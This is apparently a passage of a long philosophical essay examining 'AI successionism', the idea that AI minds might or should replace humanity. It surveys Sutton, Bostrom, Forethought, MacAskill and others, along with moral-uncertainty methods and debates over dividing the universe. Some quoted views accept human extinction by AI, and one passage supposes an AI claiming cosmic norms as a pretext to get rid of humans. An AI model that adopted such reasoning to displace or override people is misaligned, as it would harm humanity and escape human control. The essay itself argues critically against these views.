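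Patel accepted all of this. But it is a forecast about power, and even if it is correct, it doesn't imply that humans will die out or that the result will be good. Sutton himself said that some possible outcomes are bad, but he still encouraged people to feel proud, because he sees designed minds as the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust and stars, planets, and life. As with other appeals to cosmic evolution, the sequence of stages alone gives us no reason to help bring about the next one.

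Sutton also compares AIs to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts a *Wall Street Journal* essay at length, quotes him asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He told Patel that we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified by them.

Patel replied that kinship isn't enough. Nazis were human, and we would worry about handing power to a future generation if we expected it to be Nazi. Parents don't plan their children's whole lives, but they try to make them honest and unwilling to do harm, and Patel suggested aiming for the same with AI. The comparison with children also fails because children start out weak, and the rest of society can restrain those who grow up violent. An AI might be stronger than its makers from the beginning and exist in a million copies.

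Sutton agreed about teaching general principles, and added that any change should be voluntary, "rather than imposed on people". This is a large concession, because most people may never volunteer. The condition is also hard to reconcile with his answer when the *Journal* asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. He said that if we really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK".

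In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher, much like Scheffler, thinks our own lives could be more meaningful if human-like lives continue after our deaths. He thinks robots with a mix of human and non-human qualities could provide some of those lives. This is a reason to have artificial offspring as well as human ones. It would support having them instead of human ones only if human descendants were impossible or unlikely to last.

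### Does greater intelligence give greater moral status?

People who hope for more intelligent successors may assume that a superior mind would matter more than ours, as most of us think a human matters more than a frog. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel considers how this might be true.

A successor might have much more of something that already gives humans their moral status, such as the capacity for pleasure, reason or friendship. It wouldn't necessarily matter more than we do, because we usually think that everyone above some threshold has full and equal status. Someone who feels joy and sorrow intensely doesn't matter more than someone calm, and a brilliant logician doesn't matter more than anyone else. If that's right, a superintelligence would be our equal no matter how far above the threshold it was. Schwitzgebel allows, though, that an enormous difference in degree might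 eventually become a difference in kind.

A successor might also have some capacity we can't conceive of. A sea turtle can feel pain but can't think about moral rules, and there may be something beyond us in the same way. We can't rule this out, but we also couldn't use it as a reason to build one machine rather than another, because we wouldn't know what to look for.

AIs might also be hard to count. Schwitzgebel imagines one that can split into a hundred copies and later merge. It is unclear whether such an AI should get the consideration we owe to one person, a hundred, or some number in between, and there may be no right answer.

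Happier successors could have strong claims even if their moral status was only equal to ours. If they were super-beneficiaries, who gain more well-being than we do from the same resources, treating their interests equally might mean giving them more than we get. But they would have such claims only once they existed, because moral status concerns how to treat existing beings and doesn't give a merely possible mind a right to be created. Similarly, people who rank humans above dogs don't conclude that dogs should die out to make room for more humans.

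### Heirs for a doomed humanity

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) write that humanity has great value and that we should try to save it. They would turn to artificial heirs only if a slow disaster, such as runaway climate change or repeated outbreaks of incurable viruses, was about to make the Earth uninhabitable for us. These heirs would be humanoid robots that learn to imitate particular people, including their voices, memories, tastes and habits. In Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, a mother similarly wants the robot Klara to take the place of her sick daughter.

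Since nobody could build billions of these robots, someone would have to decide whom to copy and which human traits to leave out. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that a divided world could settle this by voting, so they would leave it to a machine-learning algorithm that picks out what is best in us. But the algorithm would need a standard of what is best. If its designers supplied one, they would be making the choice themselves, and if it learned from human judgements, it would reproduce our disagreements. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that people could decide democratically to rely on the algorithm, which would make its choices more legitimate but wouldn't supply the missing standard.

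Erler's *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024) objects that Lavazza and Vilaça accept human extinction too quickly, and that the effort of creating AI heirs might be better spent on preventing it. One possible cause of extinction is a hostile superintelligence, which would probably try to take the heirs' computers for its own use. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of heirs might be able to stop it, but Erler answers that an AI network strong enough to protect the heirs could probably have protected us as well.

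Erler nevertheless thinks it reasonable to have some insurance in case we fail to prevent extinction. Panickssery, who rejects AI successors in general, agrees that it would be worth trying to create a worthy one if extinction were nearly inevitable. Replying to Erler, Lavazza and Vilaça say that they still want AI heirs but don't want anyone to hasten our extinction because we are imperfect.

Successors who take nothing from us, because humanity is already doomed, are hard to object to. But it is difficult to decide when humanity is really doomed. Governments with successors in reserve might take less care to prevent a disaster, and people who expected to have copies of themselves might give up on everyone else too early.

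### Would the successors feel anything?

The robots in this plan would probably not be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça think they would still have some value, because they could preserve our knowledge and behave well towards each other. They might also restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards conscious beings. The philosopher Walter Glannon asked in a commentary whether creating such successors could produce any value. Lavazza and Vilaça answered that the robots could at least be witnesses to the valuable things humans had done, and might one day bring conscious minds into being. On this account, the robots would matter mostly because they might lead to conscious beings.

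Erler thinks few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker who might acquire encyclopaedic knowledge or play the piano superbly but would be completely unaware of it. He also imagines a world of unconscious systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that keep improving on one another in science and the arts. A hedonist must say this world is worth nothing. An objective-list theorist could count its knowledge and achievements, but Erler doubts that these have much value without any experience. He concludes that creating successors makes much more sense if they are conscious.

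In Faggella's interview *Martin Rees*, subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", the cosmologist also makes consciousness the condition for giving way to AI successors. That can't be the only condition, since conscious successors might be miserable or cruel. Also, nobody knows how to check whether they are conscious.

In 2017, Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed a test for conscious experience in machines. Questioners ask a machine whether it thinks of itself as more than its physical parts, what it thinks of reincarnation and swapping bodies, and whether it would prefer certain events to be in its future rather than its past. They reasoned that a machine without experience would struggle to understand such questions, provided it hadn't learned the answers from humans. But language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing about inner life, and Lavazza and Vilaça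 accept that advanced ones could easily pass.

Suppose that conscious machines pass 95% of the time and unconscious imitators 90% of the time, and that we start out thinking there is an even chance that a machine is conscious. If it passes, the probability that it is conscious becomes

(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51

so we have learned almost nothing. Robots that copy particular people would be especially hard to test, because they would learn to talk about their feelings exactly as those people did. Engineers could instead keep a machine away from everything humans have written about experience, but it would then be a poor heir to human culture. Researchers can also look inside a machine for the structures that produce consciousness, but theories of consciousness disagree about what those structures are.

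How much this uncertainty matters depends on the alternative. If humanity is doomed anyway, successors with a small chance of feeling something may be better than nothing, as long as they aren't likely to suffer. If humanity is doing well, we have the same good reason to wait as we did with hedonium.

### A wiser civilisation as the successor

In Faggella's interview *Joe Carlsmith*, Carlsmith instead sees our successor as a civilisation that grows wiser rather than a single entity. In his view, AIs would be tools that help people think more clearly, become better philosophers and stay truer to what is good.

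This approach has the great advantage that nobody has to answer the hard questions first. A wiser civilisation could study consciousness for centuries before deciding whether to create new kinds of mind. It might eventually agree with Shiller, but with much better evidence than he has. Calling the AIs "tools" is harder to defend if some of them turn out to be conscious, because they would then have their own interests and perhaps a claim to take part in the decision.

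### The cosmic host

Carlsmith's civilisation would still start from human values. Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that we should be concerned with more than human welfare and human norms. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", a being or group of beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced alien civilisations, superintelligences, whoever is running our world as a simulation, or a god. If the universe is infinite or there are many universes, advanced civilisations very probably exist somewhere, even if too far away for us ever to meet.

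The host's members may have developed common norms, as countries have developed laws of war. Bostrom gives several reasons to respect them.

- It may be prudent, because the host's response to us could depend on how we behave.
- Morality itself may partly consist of such norms.
- We may owe others some deference. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment on a train has asked to keep the window open, you have a reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to close it.
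- The host's members probably know far more than we do, so they may be better judges of what is right.

Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence we build should be a good cosmic citizen, meaning one that is modest, cooperative and respectful of the host's norms. He doesn't say it should replace us, and he expects the norms may leave citizens some resources to use as they please. But he suggests that the host may want us to build superintelligence, and may dislike delays that make it much more likely we never will.

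However, we don't know what the host wants. The other passengers in the train example have made a request, but we have received none. A host might want us to build superintelligence soon, to wait, or never to build it. Bostrom hopes that a superintelligence could work out the norms better than we can, but this gives us no way to check its answer, so an AI that wanted to get rid of us could claim that the norms required it.

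The argument is more useful as a warning against greed. Bostrom points out that most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI with similarly modest wants would be easier for humans or aliens to live with. This is a reason to prefer a successor that can be satisfied with a share, even for people who don't believe in a cosmic host.

### The public debate of 2026

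The dispute about successors goes back at least to 2015, when Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist for opposing a takeover by digital minds. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes a message from August 2014 in which Musk, already worried, hoped that humans were not just a "biological boot loader". A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing more to do.

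On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects the reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also took Musk to mean that we are building a successor species. *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader...* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes the post as a new version of Musk's old warning and adds that he is still concerned about safety.

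Musk's later comments don't fit the harshest reading. In Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of an interview broadcast on 1 December, he says that humans may be only a boot loader but that he is still on humanity's side. He says superintelligence would ideally protect us, and suggests that it should aim to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. His October post is consistent with this, since a machine can spread to the stars without replacing anyone, though he didn't say there what would happen to the people.

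Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes against the idea of a posthuman future, argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the debate has been too narrow because the word "successionism" covers only people who want separate AIs to take over. It leaves out the many people in Silicon Valley who want to become posthuman themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres expects the result for everyone else to be the same in both cases, because posthumans would have no use for ordinary humans and would want the resources those humans consume.

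Torres is right that a label for one route can hide another, and that people who don't want to be uploaded have reason to worry about both. But wanting to change yourself is different from wanting others to disappear. Torres calls the hope that humans and posthumans will both live on the "coexistence view" and finds it totally implausible. That assumes posthumans would keep only what was useful to them. If they cared about us, or about keeping promises, they might let us live on even if we weren't useful, though competition for resources could make such promises hard to keep. Torres also criticises Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In the passage Torres quotes, Amodei says that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, and he doesn't mention anyone dying out.

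Samuel offers a humanist answer to both groups. Like Williams, she thinks things are valuable only to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. She also thinks humanists have to say which changes they would welcome, because humans have always changed, as when farming altered the shape of our jaws.

Nobody seems to have surveyed people directly on whether they would accept replacement by AI. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the few people who believe humans should get out of the way "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence", as Slashdot quotes him. Most Americans in the Blue Rose poll rejected a world run by superintelligent AI, and presumably even more would reject extinction.

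Voluntary replacement would need almost everyone to agree. If one person in a thousand refused and raised children who felt the same, humanity would continue unless someone stopped them, because there would be 8 million of them, roughly as many people as lived on Earth when farming began.

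## How should the choice be made while people disagree?

Almost any target for advanced AI would have determined opponents, and people may never all agree, even after careful reflection. Those who have to act anyway can weigh the rival moral theories against each other, divide resources between them, or put off choosing a target.

### Weighing theories by how likely they are

A single person can also be divided between moral theories when deciding what an AI should aim at. Following the theory you find most likely can go badly, as Newberry and Ord (2021) show in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Suppose you are 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true, but find ten versions of it equally likely, so each gets 9%. If you give the remaining 10% to egoism, egoism is the theory you find most likely, and following it may require you to do something you are 90% sure is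 wrong.

Many philosophers prefer to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. You score every option under each theory, multiply each score by your credence in that theory (how likely you think it is to be true), and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose you have 95% credence in humanism, the view that human beings should flourish, and 5% in total hedonism. The scores below are invented, except that hedonium again produces 500 times as much pleasure as humans do.

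| Option | Humanism (95%) | Total hedonism (5%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans settle the universe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hedonium everywhere | −1,000 | 50,000 | 1,550 |

The last figure is

0.95 × (−1,000) + 0.05 × 50,000 = 1,550

Under the rule, you should make hedonium even if you are 95% sure that it would be a catastrophe. The human future would rank higher only if your credence in hedonism were below about 2.2%.

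This can happen in less exotic decisions too. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, compare the view that more happy lives make the world better with the view that only people who already exist count. Suppose everyone alive could give up a tenth of their quality of life for a century to settle 100,000 planets, each with a tenth of the Earth's population living half as well for 200,000 years. The gain on the first view would be 100 million times as large as the loss on the second, so a credence of about one in 100 million in the first view would be enough to favour settling the planets.

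Greaves and Ord accept that some results of this kind discredit the method. For example, a tiny credence that it is wonderful to set cats on fire shouldn't decide what we do. But they also point out that we sensibly insure our homes against unlikely fires, and they think settling planets is more like insurance, because few people find it repugnant. The hedonium example is a hard case by that test. A 5% credence in hedonism is not absurdly small, but letting it decide would mean overriding a theory you are nearly sure of, in a choice that would kill everyone according to that theory.

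The method also needs a common scale for the two theories' scores, and neither theory provides one. If you multiplied all the humanist scores by 100, the human future would win easily. When theories agree about some cases, we can use those cases to set the scale, but humanists and hedonists may not even agree on what makes an ordinary life better.

You could instead cap how much any theory can have at stake. The gap between the two options is 1,100 points for humanism and 49,900 for hedonism. Multiplied by credence, these gaps become 1,045 and 2,495, so hedonism outweighs humanism. With a cap of 10,000 points, hedonism's weighted gap falls to 500 and the human future wins. But hedonism would still outweigh humanism with any cap above 20,900, and it is hard to see what could justify one cap over another. A cap also makes you ignore real differences, because once a theory reaches the limit,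 a disaster ten times as large counts for no more.

### A moral parliament

Bostrom's parliamentary model doesn't need a common scale. In the version he described in a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, each theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it, and you do whatever they decide after bargaining and voting. A theory doesn't get more seats because it implies higher stakes, but its delegates can give way on some issues to get what they want on others. In Bostrom's example, someone who gives 90% credence to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of their income to reducing the risk of human extinction.

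The delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This stops a majority from ignoring everyone else. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon notice this, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can assume they keep believing in the lottery.

With your credences, the parliament has 95 humanists and 5 hedonists. The humanists believe that without a deal there is a 5% chance of hedonium everywhere, which makes the vote worth only

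0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = 45

to them. Now someone proposes making hedonium everywhere except in the Milky Way, where humans would live. Suppose humanists score this at 99, because one galaxy gives them nearly everything they want, and hedonists score it at just under 50,000. Both groups much prefer it to the lottery, so it passes.

This compromise also has the highest total expected score, at about 2,594 points. If no compromise is available, the parliament chooses to let humanity live, but hedonium has the highest total expected score.

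The parliament also has faults. Like majority voting, it can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If it takes decisions one at a time, it may also make a series of choices that is worse by every theory's standards than some other series. Settling every decision in a single bargain would avoid this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord think some inconsistency is almost unavoidable if the parliament is to keep extreme theories from taking over.

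Bargains also depend on what happens if the talks fail. In real negotiations there is usually a fact about this. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) points out that there is no such fact about theories in someone's head, so we have to stipulate one. If failure would be terrible according to the theory you believe and only slightly bad according to one you barely believe, the result can still be what the second theory recommends. A parliament therefore makes it harder for an extreme theory to dominate, but doesn't rule it out.

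### Dividing the universe

Under the delegates' compromise, which Bostrom favours in *Superintelligence*, humanity would keep one galaxy and the rest of the universe would be devoted to pleasure. Hedonists would give up only about one part in a hundred billion of the universe. The compromise would suit them if they would settle for nearly all of what they want, and it would suit humanists who have no use for more than one galaxy.

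A strict hedonist would still object. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), Häggström points out that the other galaxies become hedonium whichever option Bostrom chooses, so the choice affects only the Milky Way. He supposes the Milky Way could hold 10²⁴ thriving beings under the compromise, or 10⁴⁵ even happier ones without it. He doubts that calling the loss a tiny fraction is any better than defending a murder by saying that seven billion other people are still alive. Yet he admits he shares Bostrom's preference.

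Häggström is right that someone certain of hedonism can't excuse the loss this way. But the division is more attractive to people who are unsure. For them, giving up one galaxy's worth of pleasure is a small sacrifice to avoid what would be a catastrophe if hedonism is false.

People with other views would do badly out of it. Someone who wants the universe left wild would lose nearly all of it. Anyone who thinks each additional similar experience adds less value would see little point in filling a hundred billion galaxies with the same bliss. If two groups each want as much of the universe as possible for incompatible purposes, each can have only a fraction of what it wants.

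A simpler rule would divide resources in proportion to credence. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor who might on this basis give 60% of her donations to global health charities and the rest to a rival cause. If the rule were applied to a hundred billion galaxies, your credences would give hedonism five billion and humanism 95 billion, though humanists might not need most of theirs. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt notice a problem with the standard formula for a fair bargain. It can rate tossing a weighted coin for the whole sum as highly as dividing it. Few donors would consider the two equally good, and a coin toss would be a terrible substitute for division when the universe is at stake.

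Humans and digital minds could make a similar compromise. According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, an economy with vast numbers of digital minds would produce far more than one without them, so humans could do well with a small share. For example, 1% of an economy a thousand times the size of ours would be ten times what we have now. As with the divided universe, humans would be safe only if someone could make the digital minds keep the agreement.

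### Trade between people with different values

People can improve on a fixed division by trading. Forethought gives the example of a collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He can buy most of them without owning much of the world's wealth, because nobody else wants them as badly. People can also trade for moral reasons. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter, Bob can agree to recycle in exchange for Annie not littering, and both will think the world is better as a result.

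Bargaining between groups with different values could matter a great deal after superintelligence. If most people care little about digital minds, a minority who care a lot could pay for them to be treated better. Groups that want nearby galaxies, or want resources right away, could trade with groups that don't mind distance or delay. AI could also find more of these bargains and make contracts that nobody can break.

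Two groups can sometimes get what they want from the same resources. Hedonists care about bliss, and some objective-list theorists care mainly about wisdom, so they might create minds that are both blissful and wise. But this works only if making the minds wiser doesn't make them much less blissful. If each group wants as much as possible of something very specific, and the two things can't be combined, they have little reason to trade. Groups that seem close may even find it harder to trade than groups with little in common. For example, two people who both value worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

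Trade also goes badly when people can make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. People with good values may lose most of their resources this way, because they are less willing to make threats themselves.

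Even a few threats that people carry out could ruin a good future. Suppose that 99% of resources produce happiness worth 1 per unit, while the other 1% produce suffering that is 50 times as bad. The total is then

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49

so 1% of the resources have destroyed about half the value. Forethought concludes that we should try hard to prevent such threats, even at considerable cost. It hasn't studied the problem in depth, and it isn't sure that people with different values could agree on a stable legal system that would prevent them. So a division of the universe can't simply let everyone do as they like with their share. It also needs rules about what nobody may do, and those rules will reflect some values more than others.

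Even without threats, trade requires many kinds of people to have something to trade. If a few people control everything, the best moral views may have no one to bargain for them. Majority rule is also a problem, because a majority may ban something that it objects to only slightly but that a minority values above all else.

### Nozick's framework of many communities

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argued that people differ too much for any one society to be best for all of them. He proposed a framework in which "utopia will consist of utopias" (quoted in Ramsahoye 2026, *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*). People could found communities or join any that would accept them. A community could be as strict or as communal as its members wished, but it could not force anyone to stay.

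Letting communities live by different views of well-being would appeal to people who disagree about it. One community could spend its days in experience machines while its neighbours farm, pray or study mathematics. Nobody would have to prove the others wrong, and people could learn from how each community turned out.

However, the framework depends on people being able to leave. Ramsahoye worries that advanced AI could help communities close their borders, block outside ideas, or even manufacture members who would never want to leave. One expansionist culture could also take over all the rest. Defending against such a takeover may itself trap people, since a community that blocks every foreign influence can easily stop its members from leaving.

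The framework also works best for people who already exist. A mind that engineers design for a particular community never chose to join it, and hedonium couldn't want to leave. Nor would everybody accept that they should not interfere with what other communities do. If a community breeds animals to torture them, the right to found their own community doesn't help the animals. Nozick's framework is therefore a good answer to disagreements about how to live one's own life, but a much weaker answer to disagreements about which minds should exist and how to treat them.

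### The long reflection and viatopia

People could also postpone the choice. Toby Ord and William MacAskill have both promoted a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what the best kind of society would be. In his January 2026 essay for Forethought, MacAskill treats this as one possible form of viatopia, which is any intermediate society on course for a future close to the best possible, whatever that turns out to be. He compares aiming for viatopia to climbing to higher ground when lost, before choosing a route.

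MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians decide what the ideal society looks like and aim straight for it. He thinks they have a bad record, because each generation has been confident about its ideal and later generations have found it appalling. The piecemeal approach, which Karl Popper defended, is to fix the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill sees a lot of sense in this, but doubts that it would work for superintelligence, when many huge problems will arrive together. For example, we couldn't use it to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom.

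A viatopia would start with things that are useful whatever people end up wanting, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, and the ability to trade and avoid war. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to examine their values, and make better arguments more likely to persuade people. MacAskill presents the list as provisional.

Defining a viatopia as a society on course for a very good future has a weakness, because we can only be sure we have built one if we know where it is heading. The list is more useful in practice but easier to dispute, because a society could have wealth, peace and free debate and still persuade itself to choose something dreadful.

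### What could people lose by choosing badly?

Postponing matters most if a decent future could still fall far short of a very good one. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, puts our chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects that a future in which we survive will be less than 10% as good as the best we could feasibly reach. Taking the figures as exactly 80% and 10%, removing every threat to survival would gain

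0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02

or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making the futures in which we survive as good as possible would gain

0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

The reason for this pessimism is that a single mistake could cost most of the value. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and a restored natural world. It might still go badly wrong by some moral standards, for instance if its population is far too small, or if its people have the wrong idea of well-being. Forethought suggests thinking of the future's value as a product of many factors. If there are five and a society achieves 70% of what is possible on each, the result is

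0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

so a society that does fairly well at everything gets only about a sixth of the possible value.

Under these percentages, calling one future less than half as good as another means that you would give it up for a 50% chance of the better future and a 50% chance of extinction. Forethought accepts that, on its view, many futures that seem wonderful are worse, even if guaranteed, than a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction. Most people would surely refuse that gamble, and they can reasonably reply that they don't value the future this way. They still have reason to worry about particular mistakes, such as mistreating digital minds. The claim that most of the value is at stake is much more convincing to people who think that a future a billion times larger could be a billion times better.

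### Delay costs lives

About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all these deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to around 600 million more deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Considering only people who already exist, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes his summary of the best plan in many cases, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

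A rough calculation shows what the argument depends on. If a ten-year delay costs 600 million of the 8 billion people now alive, it saves more of them than it costs only if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by more than

600 million / 8,000 million = 7.5%

in percentage points. The figure changes completely if future people count. In his earlier essay *Astronomical Waste*, as *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* explains, Bostrom argued that preventing extinction matters far more than speed, because extinction would also rule out all the people who might one day live among the stars. On that view, a very small reduction in risk would justify waiting ten years.

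But people could postpone choosing a target without postponing cures. They could use AI to treat cancer while refusing to let anyone claim other galaxies or give an AI a permanent goal. Whether this would work depends on how powerful an AI the cures require. If only a superintelligence could stop ageing, people would have to trust one before they had finished reflecting, or else wait for the cure.

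Waiting could also make compromise harder. Forethought points out that people today might get most of what they want from a fairly small share of future resources. Once they are immensely rich and have those things, they may care only about having more, which would make them harder to satisfy. This is a reason to agree on some protections early, such as reserving a galaxy for humans, even if we decide what to do with most of the universe later.

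### Someone has to enforce the wait

A single company or state could end the reflection by acting on its own. In *Viatopia and Buy-In*, Arel (2025) argues that people must first agree not to make large, irreversible changes before they have thought things through, and then act on what they conclude. Arel is hopeful that AI companies, governments and the public could all come to support this, because most people would be content in a rich and safe world. But Arel also accepts that a country that adopted viatopia alone might fall behind its rivals, so viatopia would probably require new international institutions.

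A few ambitious people can break a delay, even if contented people may put up with it. Space is the clearest example. If the first to reach a star system can keep it, those who wait while others set off may lose their chance to claim one. An authority strong enough to stop anyone from setting off would also be strong enough to impose its own target, which is the kind of lock-in that postponing the choice is meant to prevent.

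MacAskill recommends explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. For example, states could ban claims to other star systems for thirty years, after which the ban would lapse unless they renewed it. The time limit would restrict the mandate of whatever authority enforced the ban, but it couldn't guarantee that a powerful authority would give up its position when the mandate ended. Several independent bodies would be safer, though slower to act in an emergency.

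### Waiting is not neutral

Keeping options open favours some targets over others. Hedonists lose little by waiting a thousand years, because the stars will still supply energy. Waiting is worse for those who want to preserve wild species or people alive today, since any that die out or die in the meantime are gone. Someone who thinks that technology corrupts people won't accept that scientific power is useful for any goal. A society that rewards good arguments will favour people who are good at arguing, and their values may not be the best.

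Dividing up resources has the same difficulty. Forethought expects that any way of allocating the resources of space will look catastrophic to people with certain moral views. Some environmentalists, and some people who care mainly about preventing suffering, want nearly all of space left untouched. People who think a planet of flourishing lives is better than bare rock would see that as wasting most of what the universe could offer.

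Viatopia and a divided universe both take a side, so their defenders have to argue that the losers would fare better under them than under the alternatives. This is true for many of the losers, because people who dislike a temporary ban on settling space can still campaign against it, but they couldn't campaign against hedonium after it had replaced them. The argument is weaker for those who need help immediately, such as animals in factory farms and people who are dying. A society that postponed choosing its final goal would still owe them that help.
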